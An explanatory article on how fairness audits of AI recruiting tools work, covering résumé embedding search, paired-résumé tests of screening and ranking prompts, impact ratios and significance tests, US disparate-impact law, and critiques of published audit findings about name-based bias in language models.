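# Fairness audits of AI recruiting tools: what tests of prompts, hiring data and candidate summaries can and cannot show

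## How AI recruiting assistants work and what a fairness audit measures

A recruiting assistant is software that uses a language model to search for, screen, rank or summarise job candidates for a recruiter. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and can then respond to instructions with text, such as a score or a paragraph about a candidate. Employers use these tools mostly near the start of hiring, when one vacancy can draw hundreds or thousands of applications and a recruiter has time to read only some of them.

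A fairness audit tests whether such a tool treats demographic groups alike. Academic researchers, vendors, employers and outside firms all run audits. The method descends from experiments in which researchers sent employers matched résumés under different names. A few jurisdictions, including New York City, now require audits. What an audit can establish depends on which stage of the hiring process the auditor examines.

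### One application, from upload to interview

Suppose 200 women and 250 men apply for an accounting job. One of the women has nine years of experience and a three-year gap in her employment. An AI recruiting assistant finds her application in a search, scores it and summarizes it for a recruiter. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) modelled the search and summary stages in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* on interviews with several corporations that use language models in hiring. Products vary, and some employers use only one of these stages.

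To search résumés, the software uses an embedding model to turn the job posting and each résumé into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the software can match a résumé containing "ran the month-end close" to a posting containing "financial reporting", which a search for exact words would miss.

To compare two embeddings, the software treats each as an arrow and measures the angle between them. Their cosine similarity is the dot product of the two lists of numbers (multiply the matching entries, then add) divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if each list had only two numbers, a posting at (3, 4) and a résumé at (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a résumé at (4, 0) would have a similarity of 12 / (5 ×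 4) = 0.6. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The software then sorts the résumés by similarity and keeps those at the top. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a simulation that kept the top 10% for each job description.

A name can affect the result even if nobody writes a rule about names, because it is part of the text and so shifts the arrow a little. That shift won't matter to the accountant if her résumé is far above the cut-off, but it can decide the outcome if she is one of forty people close to it.

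If she gets through, a language model evaluates her. The software sends the model her résumé, the job description and a prompt, which is a written instruction. With a screening prompt, the model judges one candidate at a time and gives a yes or no or a score. With a ranking prompt, it orders several candidates or chooses among them. An auditor can test this stage directly by changing only an identity cue in the résumé (anything that signals a group, such as a name, pronoun, club or college), keeping everything else the same, including the prompt, and checking whether the result changes.

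The score may also depend on a success profile, a description or model of a good hire that the vendor or employer draws from past or current employees. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor pymetrics builds one. Its tool scores applicants on how they play online games, without résumés or a language model, but the same logic applies to tools that use them. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing those employees. An auditor can therefore also examine the hiring data, including who is in the profile, who chose them, and what they have in common besides being good at the job. If nearly all the accountants in a profile have unbroken careers, a three-year gap can count against an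 applicant even before anyone writes a prompt.

The assistant next writes a summary, following a prompt that might ask for 100 words in the third person on the candidate's experience. The auditor can generate summaries for two résumés that differ only in an identity cue and compare them. Texts are harder to compare than scores because two summaries can both be accurate even if one opens with the accountant's nine years of experience and the other with the gap.

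The recruiter then decides, outside the software, whom to interview, perhaps after reading the full résumé or perhaps only the summary.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Fairness audits use the two concepts of discrimination in American employment law. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of group membership. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule selects groups at different rates.

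The main federal statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court interpreted it to cover disparate impact as well. The company had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements had little to do with job performance and disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even so.

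But a gap in selection rates does not decide a case. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes the steps courts follow. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity.

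A tool can fail on treatment and still pass on impact. Suppose that with names removed, it would advance 100 of the 200 women and 100 of the 250 men, because the women who applied have stronger résumés. With names restored, it drops 20 of those women because of their names. It now advances 80 of the 200 women and still advances 100 of the 250 men, so both groups have a selection rate of 40%.

Conversely, suppose a tool rejects everyone with a career gap of more than two years. Swapping names doesn't change its decisions, because a man with the same gap is also rejected. But if more women than men have taken time out to raise children, women will advance at a lower rate.

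The statistical test for disparate treatment matches the legal category only loosely. Legally, disparate treatment depends on what the employer intended, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains. An experiment with swapped names can prove that the name changed the output, but it cannot show whether the employer intended that effect.

### The impact ratio and the z-test

The usual measure of disparate impact is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool or employer advances. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

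If the tool advances 60 of the 200 women and 100 of the 250 men, the rates are 30% and 40%, and the ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the threshold. In small groups, chance alone can produce a ratio like that, so auditors also test for statistical significance. Bommasani and colleagues use the pooled two-proportion z-test, which works as follows.

1. Pool the groups to get one overall rate: (60 + 100) / (200 + 250) = 0.356.
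2. Work out how much the difference between two groups of this size would vary by chance if both had that same underlying rate: √(0.356 × 0.644 × (1/200 + 1/250)) = 0.045. This is the standard error.
3. Divide the observed difference by the standard error: (0.30 − 0.40) / 0.045 ≈ −2.2.

By convention, a result is significant when z is at least 1.96 in either direction. If the groups had equal prospects, chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. Bommasani and colleagues define adverse impact as a ratio below 0.8 together with a significant difference, and the example meets both conditions.

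A result can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. If the applicant pool is halved and the rates stay the same, 30 of 100 women and 50 of 125 men advance. The ratio is still 0.75, but z falls to about 1.6 and the auditor can no longer rule out chance. With 20,000 applicants in each group and rates of 38% and 40%, z is about 4.1, but the ratio is 0.95, well above the cutoff. A small employer can therefore have a serious problem that a significance test may miss, while a very large one can get significant results for gaps that few people would call serious.

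The result also depends on the stage at which one counts. Suppose the recruiter interviews 20 of the 60 women whom the tool advanced and 25 of the 100 men. Then 10% of each original group gets an interview, so the whole process shows no adverse impact even though the tool does. Conversely, two successive stages with a ratio of 0.85 each pass on their own but fail together, at 0.72. Under the federal rules, when the whole process shows no adverse impact, agencies examine a single component only in unusual circumstances. A plaintiff in court, however, has to identify the particular practice at fault.

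The four-fifths rule may not last much longer as federal policy. It belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, adopted with other federal bodies in 1978. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the existing requirements might apply to AI selection tools. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) reports that the agency voted 2–1 on 8 December to drop the selection standards. According to the National Law Review, an earlier federal agenda projected that the change would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect other agencies' use of the Guidelines.

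None of this repeals disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. Daily Report points out that only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove it. The calculation remains useful whatever happens to the 0.8 threshold, which was always a rule of thumb.

### What the output leaves out

Most of the tests described so far are output-level audits, which examine only the score, rank or text a tool produces, and not its data, its inner workings or what people do with the output. Outsiders often can't do any other kind of audit because vendors keep their systems private. An output-level audit is also a reasonable way to study a tool whose output is the decision. For example, if a score below some threshold means automatic rejection, an auditor who has the scores and the threshold can tell who was rejected.

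The problem is indirect influence, an effect on who is hired that passes through an intermediate step. One such step is a proxy, a feature that is correlated with a protected trait but isn't one itself. The accountant's career gap is a proxy for sex. Wilson and Caliskan mention location and even word choice as signals a model can use to infer who somebody is. A test that swaps the name but leaves the gap in place will correctly show no difference between the two versions, but it will miss the effect of the gap. An auditor who knows which applicants are women could detect that effect in selection rates for real applicants, but could not tell from those rates whether the gap, the name or something else caused it, or whether the feature is legitimately relevant to the job.

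The recruiter's reading of the output is the other intermediate step. An auditor can measure whether summaries for women are shorter or less positive in tone, but any harm occurs when a recruiter reads two summaries and calls one candidate. A difference in tone may not affect that choice, and two summaries with identical tone scores may still leave quite different impressions if one leads with the candidate's experience and the other with an employment gap. Seshadri and colleagues checked their text measures against the preferences of human-resources staff, which is better than trusting the measures alone, though a stated preference may not match a hiring decision.

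Recruiters may not correct the tool's mistakes. Wilson and Caliskan warn of automation bias, the tendency to see a machine's recommendation as objective and trust it over conflicting judgments from other sources. They add that recruiters have their own biases.

### How many employers use these tools, and who checks the result

How much the recruiter's reading matters depends on how often a recruiter reads at all. Published figures on how often that happens differ widely, as do figures on adoption.

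The most informative survey of adoption comes from SHRM, a professional association for human resources (HR) staff, which questioned 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. It found that 39% of their organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among extra-large organisations, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé-writing tools, found that 87% of hiring managers use AI in at least one stage of recruitment. That includes managers who use it to write job postings; 58% use it to review résumés and applications. Much of the variation seems to come from how surveys ask the question. A 2024 Rutgers survey, cited by Carey in *New Jersey Takes The Lead On AI Accountability In The Workplace*, found that 63% of participating New Jersey employers use AI tools to recruit or make hiring decisions.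 Liu, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel*, measured New Jersey employers' use in each phase of hiring instead of relying on a single yes-or-no question. They found modest use throughout, highest in finding candidates and lowest in collecting and assessing information about them. It seems safe to say that a large minority of American employers, and most of the biggest, use some AI in HR, but it is much less clear how many let it judge applicants.

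On human review the surveys are further apart still:

| Source | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, on an earlier Resume Genius survey | Hiring managers | 6% say AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review |
| MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) | 1,000 US human-resources employees, through an online polling service | 65% say AI rejects applicants before human review |
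| HR Tech Feed's *Survey* | Companies that use AI | 26% require human oversight for every rejection |

None of these figures deserves much weight. Differences in wording probably explain part of the gap between 6% and 65%. The Resume Genius survey had a separate answer, which 19% chose, for AI that screens people out under rules set by humans. A filter that discards applicants without an accounting licence could fall under that answer but count as automatic rejection in another survey. Both Resume Genius and MyPerfectResume also sell résumé help, so they stand to gain when job seekers fear automated rejection.

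Records from deployed tools provide stronger evidence, but only about certain employers. In the pymetrics data, a position drew 2,404 applications on average, and the software marked 41.8% of applications "do not recommend". Bommasani and colleagues treat that mark as equivalent to a rejection because nobody could review so many applications by hand. Their inference from volume is plausible, although employers were free to look at any applicant. Recruiters do consider low-ranked applicants when there are fewer applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which employers short-listed between 18% and 31% of the applicants whom an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half.

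## Paired-résumé tests of screening prompts

When no recruiter looks at the applications a tool marks down, the tool's answer to the screening prompt determines which applicants remain under consideration. The most direct way to audit that answer is a paired-résumé test, in which the auditor submits two résumés that differ only in an identity cue.

### From field experiments to language models

Economists developed the method to study human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés under distinctively White or distinctively Black names. Résumés with White names drew 50% more callbacks, about 3.2 percentage points above the 6.5% rate for Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500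 companies and found a smaller gap. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that gap as 2.1 points, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports it as 1.6 points for applications to the same occupation at the same employer.

Keita and colleagues point out that a name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race and sex. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), a follow-up to the larger field experiment, reports that across the experiment's 76 first names, race and sex accounted for nearly all the variation in how often employers made contact. This eases the concern somewhat, because it mattered little which Black woman's name an application carried. But the result doesn't show whether employers reacted to race itself or to something they associated with it, such as class.

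With a language model, the test goes like this:

1. Fix one application, including the work history, education and skills.
2. Copy it and change only the identity cue. The accountant with nine years of experience might be Emily in one version and Lakisha in the other.
3. Send both versions to the model with the same prompt, in separate conversations.
4. Repeat this for many applications and names, and count the pairs in which the decision flips, with a separate tally for each direction.

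Paired-résumé tests work better on models than on human recruiters in one respect. The auditor can submit the same résumé under two names and compare the two decisions directly, because a model has no memory of one conversation when it starts the next. A human recruiter would notice the duplicate, so field researchers have to vary the résumés and compare averages.

### Fourteen models and one yes-or-no question

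Gao and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of this kind. They took 6,006 entry-level American job postings, sampled to match the mix of companies in the 2022 field experiment, and created four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 in all. Within a pair, only the first and last names differed. They gave the model the posting's company, title, location and date, along with the candidate's profile. They prompted it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero so that the model would give its most likely answer.

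The fourteen models came from eight developers and were released between May 2023 and April 2026. The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-coded names. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Because testing fourteen models raises the chance of a false positive, the team also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. Two of the nine gaps, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were no longer significant after the correction.

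The team also tested for gender gaps, running 48,048 pairs on each of thirteen models. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. Models that favoured Black-coded names tended to favour women too.

These selected race results show how much the models differed. The last column gives the total flips in both directions divided by the number of pairs.

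| Model | Gap, White minus Black (points) | Pairs where only the White-coded name advanced | Pairs where only the Black-coded name advanced | Share of pairs that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
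| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |

GPT-oss-120b has almost no race gap, yet its decision changed in nearly 12% of pairs when the name changed. The changes went in each direction about equally often, so they nearly cancel out in the race gap, but an individual applicant could still be rejected under one name and advanced under another. Some of the changes may be noise, since identical requests can return different outputs. An auditor can measure this noise by sending the same application twice under the same name and counting how often the decision changes. Keita and colleagues included such a repeat test in their audit. Gao and colleagues did not, so the last column gives an upper limit on how often the name itself mattered.

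Similar gaps in percentage points can produce very different impact ratios, depending on how many candidates advance. GPT-3.5 advanced 91% of candidates, so a gap of 2.12 points gives Black-coded names a ratio of about 0.98. Human employers in the 2004 field experiment showed a similar gap in points, but callbacks were rare, so the ratio was about 0.67. Only Claude 3 Haiku falls below the four-fifths threshold, and it does so on gender. It advanced about 25% of candidates and favoured women by 5.80 points. That means it advanced roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79.

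### McNemar's test

The z-test treats the two groups as separate samples, so it ignores the pairing. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used, takes the pairing into account. It uses only the discordant pairs, where the two versions got different decisions. A pair in which both versions advance, or neither does, doesn't show which name the model favors.

GPT-3.5 produced 953 + 443 = 1,396 discordant pairs. The gap comes straight from these counts: (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%. If the race signalled by the name made no difference, each flip would be like a fair coin toss, and about 698 would go each way. With b and c as the two counts, the test measures the distance from an even split:

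χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

The 1 in the formula corrects slightly for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. χ² would exceed 3.84 by chance alone less than one time in twenty, so 185.6 leaves no serious doubt that GPT-3.5 favoured White-coded names in this test. For GPT-5.4-mini, with counts of 871 and 904, the same formula gives about 0.6, well within the range expected by chance.

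The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but they aren't quite, because four pairs share each posting and something odd about a posting could flip all four. Gao and colleagues therefore resampled whole postings at random, with replacement, 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. For GPT-3.5, 95% of the recalculated gaps fell between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

### Why audits disagree about the direction

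Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 reproduced patterns in its training text, and that developers then overcorrected in later models during post-training, the stage meant to make a model behave better. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, offer a similar hypothesis for gaps in favour of women and non-White candidates. This explanation is plausible, and *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* also found less bias on explicit gender and race in recent models, though bias on educational background remained. But neither Gao's team nor Gaebler's compared the same model before and after post-training. The trend in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also depends on a single model from 2023.

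Other audits of GPT-3.5 disagree with each other. The model is long out of date and is no guide to what a current recruiting assistant will do. It remains useful as history because so many auditors tested it, and comparing their results can show how much a finding depends on the test.

Gaebler and colleagues used real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, from 801 people who had submitted a résumé and recorded a video interview. They changed names, pronouns and titles to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. The models summarized each candidate and then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 rated women above men and minority candidates above White ones, the reverse of what Gao and colleagues found. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt in four ways, removed the interview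 transcripts, and repeated the test in a mostly White district in West Virginia. Most of the eleven models in the published version tended to favor the same groups. The rating gaps corresponded to differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, found a third pattern in GPT-3.5's scores. They generated about 361,000 unpaired résumés with randomly drawn work histories, education and skills, gave each a random name, and had the model score them from 0 to 100 for entry-level jobs. In a sample that large, differences in résumé quality between groups average out. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

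This pattern nearly disappears in a test of race alone. Black women scored 0.16 above White women and Black men 0.30 below White men, so Black candidates overall scored only 0.07 below White candidates. Gao and colleagues report a single race gap for each model, so their null results could reflect the same kind of cancellation. The team that ran the 361,000-résumé test later tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the team's summary, reports that all five favoured women and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. If that is right, the penalty for Black men is not limited to GPT-3.5.

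Part of the disagreement may come from differences between model versions, because "GPT-3.5" covers several. Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues list a May 2023 release. But versions can't explain everything. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé-screening audits of the same June 2023 version, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found neither, but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation.

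Prompts that an employer would probably regard as the same question can also produce different results. In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) put 32 names on ten résumés and gave GPT-3.5 three prompts. When the prompt asked for a rating of the résumé from 1 to 100, résumés with White names scored between 0.75 and 1.14 points higher than those with Hispanic, Black and Asian names. When it asked how likely the model would be to interview or hire the candidate, on the same scale, scores did not differ significantly by race.

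Which gender a model favors can also depend on the task and on how the résumés signal gender. GPT-4o-mini advanced women 1.85 percentage points more often than men in the yes-or-no test, but in the audit by Keita and colleagues it estimated a salary $899 higher for the male version of a résumé. In that audit, the women's résumés contained words such as "empathetic" and the men's contained words such as "decisive", in addition to different names. This wording accounted for part of the salary gap across models. Results also depend on whether the model sees one candidate or two. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models treated men and women almost equally on single résumés but picked the woman more often when choosing between a man and a woman.

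Finally, whether a model answers yes or no or gives a score determines which effects an auditor can see. A yes-or-no answer changes only when a candidate crosses the model's threshold, and a model that answers yes for 91% of candidates leaves few near it. A score can show smaller shifts, but the auditor then has to work out whether they matter. An and colleagues assumed that an employer would advance everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates. At that cut-off, the 0.30-point penalty lowered a Black man's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points. A penalty this small can have that effect because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. An average loss of 0.30 could mean that about 6% of candidates dropped five points while the rest kept the same score, and that those who dropped from 80 to 75 no longer advanced.

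### Checking that the test can detect bias

A model that cannot distinguish good résumés from bad ones may still treat every group alike, in which case a name-swap test would find no bias. A finding of no bias is therefore more informative when the auditor has shown that the test could have detected bias.

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, first checks that the models respond to real differences in candidate quality (a positive control). It then tries to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, relaxing the prompt and adding the kind of "culture fit" language that employers use. The effects of race and gender remained very small throughout. This is better evidence than a single null result, because a name can more easily sway a model when candidates are borderline and instructions are loose. The one systematic preference was for candidates who seemed more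 experienced, and most of it was an artifact of how the résumés were built. However, the one open-weight model, which anyone can download, reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

A positive control for quality does not show whether the model noticed the identity cue. Gaebler and colleagues checked that separately by asking each model to state the applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

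Auditors can also plant a disparity of known size in the data and see whether their method recovers it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) does this in a medical-triage test. It also calculates that the smallest effects it could reliably detect in hiring were about 0.06 of a point for ratings and half a percentage point for yes-or-no decisions. None of its 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and triage was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Given those detection limits, a gap of three points, like the one for Llama 3.1 8B, would have shown up.

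Audits can also overstate differences between groups. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns against comparing the spread across several groups with the difference between two. The gap between the highest and lowest of eight group averages will usually be larger than the gap between two averages picked in advance, even if every difference is due to chance.

### What a flipped decision proves

If two applications differ only in the name, and the decisions that change when the name is swapped favor one group more often than chance would explain, the name caused the difference. Selection rates for real applicants can't show this, because the applicants' qualifications may also differ. In GPT-3.5's ratings of the original applications in a study by Gaebler and colleagues, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants with a cut-off of 5, but less often with a cut-off of 4. The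 researchers then swapped the names to find out whether the model was responsible.

The conclusion holds for one version of the model, one prompt and one set of applications. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports gaps of up to 12 points after its researchers added details such as a company's name and culture to prompts that had shown no bias. The prompt in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* includes a job title but no duties or requirements, so the test measures something closer to a first impression than to a comparison of the candidate with the job. The team also turned off GPT-5's hidden reasoning, the working-out that some models do before they answer. An employer who leaves it on may get different decisions.

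Pairing also removes the real differences between applicants, including proxies such as the accountant's career gap. As Gaebler and colleagues point out, a system that deletes names and pronouns before the model reads the résumé would pass a name-swap test but could still penalise a group through the remaining text. The count covers only decisions to offer a phone screen, not what the recruiter does next.

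### How many pairs a clean result needs

Suppose a vendor tests 300 independent pairs and no decision flips. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The test therefore cannot rule out a flip rate of up to about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs approximates this upper limit. For an employer with 20,000 applications a year, a 1% rate would mean 200 decisions that depend on the name, and all 200 could go against the same group.

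Small biases are even harder to find when flips go in both directions. GPT-4o-mini flipped in 3.8% of pairs, with 58% of the flips favouring the Black-coded name. In a sample of 300 pairs, an auditor would expect about eleven flips, perhaps five one way and six the other, which looks like no bias. The auditor would need roughly 8,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias that small.

Repeating a test on the same résumé pairs can't replace testing more pairs. Armstrong and colleagues gathered 48,000 scores by repeating each request 50 times, but those scores cover only ten résumés and four names for each combination of race and gender. The repetition gives a more precise estimate of how GPT-3.5 treats those names on those résumés, but it doesn't show whether a fifth name, or a résumé for an eleventh occupation, would get the same treatment.

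## Tests of ranking prompts and résumé search

A screening prompt can advance every applicant, but a shortlist has a fixed number of places. If a recruiter asks for the ten best accountants and the tenth candidate's name lowers her score by a thousandth of a point, she can lose her place to the eleventh, so a small change in one score can change the result for two people.

Recruiting assistants rank candidates in two main ways. Résumé search scores each résumé separately, so another applicant can lower a candidate's rank but not her score. With a ranking prompt, a language model reads several résumés at once, so its evaluation of a candidate can depend on the other candidates and on the order of the résumés.

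### Small changes in score, large changes in rank

In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) measured both scores and ranks in a simulated résumé search. Most of them work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company. The team ranked 100 invented candidates for each of five jobs, first without identity cues and then in nine versions, each adding a different combination of sex, ethnic origin, age, place of residence, languages and disability.

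The added text changed scores by an average of only 0.0013 to 0.0074, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Yet candidates moved by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places, and between 8% and 16% of the original top ten fell out of it. The team also reports a "flip rate" of 1.6% to 3.2%, which describes the same changes to the top ten. It looks smaller because it is a share of all 100 applicants, most of whom were never near the top ten. If an average of 1.6 people leave the top ten, 1.6 others replace them, and those 3.2 people are 3.2% of the applicants.

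These figures can't show whether the software is biased against any group, because the team ranked each version only against résumés of the same version. Older women with a disability, for example, competed only with each other. In each version, ten of every hundred résumés made the top ten, so the selection rates had to be equal. If the software took the same amount off every older woman's score, their average score would fall but their ranks would stay the same.

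The team applies the four-fifths threshold to the share of the top ten that stays there, and every version passes, at 0.84 to 0.92. But this share measures how stable the list is, not whether one group advances less often than another. The team also did not measure how far a harmless edit, such as a typing error, would have moved the same candidates, so the results have no baseline for comparison. The team presents the run as a worked example of its method and did not repeat it.

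### What the 85.1% figure counts

To compare groups, an auditor has to put their résumés in the same pool. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) did this in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, using three embedding models built on the open-weight model Mistral 7B. The models, which are now dated, favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests. This is the study's main result, and it is easy to misread.

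The researchers used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put 80 names on each résumé in turn, 20 each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, all with the surname Williams. The models scored résumés as slightly more similar to job descriptions in their own occupation than to those in other occupations, by an average of 0.0437. This leaves little room for scores to differ between candidates for the same job.

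For each job description, the researchers kept the top 10% of résumés and used a chi-square test to check whether White and Black names were equally represented among them. They ran one test for each of three models in each of nine occupations, or 27 in total. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%, with no significant difference in the rest. These shares don't correspond to whole numbers of tests (8.6% of 27 is 2.3), and the paper does not explain why. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. By contrast, in later yes-or-no tests by Gao and colleagues, only GPT-3.5 favoured men.

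Black men's names did much worse than everyone else's, which the averages did not show. White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27 tests, and Black women's names did better than Black men's in two-thirds of them. White men's and White women's names did nearly equally well.

The 85.1% figure is the share of significance tests that favored White names. It doesn't measure what share of Black applicants lost a place, or how likely a White applicant is to outrank an equally qualified Black one. A test in which White names take 60% of the places counts the same as one in which they take all of them. In a large enough sample, even a tiny gap is significant, such as a split of 50,310 to 49,690 among 100,000 places.

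In a 2025 article for the Brookings Institution, Wilson and Caliskan summarized their findings by writing that Black men's names, compared with White men's, "were selected 0% of the time". This means that Black men's names did not have the advantage in any of the 27 tests. A reader could easily misread it as saying that no Black man made a shortlist.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the same data to estimate the size of the gaps. Risk science separates how severe a harm is from how likely it is, and the 85.1% figure doesn't measure severity. The team calculated the impact ratio between White men and Black men for the top 50 places in each ranking produced by GritLM, one of the three models.

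The average ratio was 0.763, a split of about 28 places to 22. Individual rankings ranged from 0.042, where one group got nearly all the places, to 1, an even split. The ratio was below the four-fifths threshold in 55% of rankings and below 0.666 in 21%.

This is much less extreme than "all 27 tests" suggests, and chance may account for part of it. The ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one, so random variation can only pull it below 1. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 50 places went to a White or a Black name, the ratio would be below 0.8 about 48% of the time. The right figure for these data is probably lower than 48%, because copies of the same résumé tend to enter the top 50 together, but the paper does not provide one.

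The second threshold is also doubtful. The team chose 0.666 because they took 30 places to 20 to be the smallest statistically significant split. But the usual chi-square formula gives (30 − 25)²/25 + (20 − 25)²/25 = 2.0 for that split, below the 3.84 needed. The smallest significant split is 32 to 18, a ratio of 0.56. The paper also restates the 85.1% figure as the chance that a White candidate outranks an equally qualified Black one, which the original tests do not support.

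The 85.1% figure combines the effect of race with the effect of how often a name appears in text. To reflect the American population, the original study used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When the researchers switched to White names that were as common as the Black names, the result reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

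If a tool penalizes rare names, and Black applicants have them more often, Black applicants will lose places more often even if the tool doesn't respond to race itself. But an auditor who wants to know what to fix has to separate the effect of a name's rarity from the effect of the race it suggests.

### Non-uniformity and exclusion

Seshadri and colleagues tested résumé search on four commercial embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. They used 154 real job postings, 525 synthetic résumés and 1,175 from a public collection, with 100 first names for each of the same four groups. Most of the figures below come from the synthetic résumés; the public ones showed similar patterns. (The team's separate tests of summaries found smaller differences.)

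Their first measure, non-uniformity, comes from Wilson and Caliskan's method. The auditor pools every version of every résumé, takes the top 5% or 10% for a posting, and uses a chi-square test to check whether the four groups have equal shares. Non-uniformity is the percentage of postings for which the test finds unequal shares. Averaged across the models, it was 3.66%. When the team combined the results for all postings in an occupation and tested each occupation once, it rose to 30.68%. The team attributes most of this increase to the larger samples, so a non-uniformity figure means little without the sample size.

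The models also favoured different groups. With Cohere's model, White women were the largest group in the top 10% in 48% of cases and Black men in 4%. With Mistral's, White men were the largest group in 73% of cases and White women in 5%. An employer can't assume that two vendors' search tools have the same bias.

The second measure, exclusion, follows individual résumés. The auditor takes each résumé in the top n, changes its name to one from another group, and checks whether it is still in the top n:

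exclusion = résumés that fall out of the top n ÷ n

Suppose the five best résumés for the accounting job have similarity scores of 0.742, 0.735, 0.731, 0.728 and 0.727, and the sixth has 0.726. The auditor changes the name on each of the five in turn, leaving the others unchanged, and each change lowers that résumé's score by 0.003. The first three stay in the top five. The fourth drops to 0.725 and the fifth to 0.724, both below the sixth résumé, so exclusion is 2/5, or 40%.

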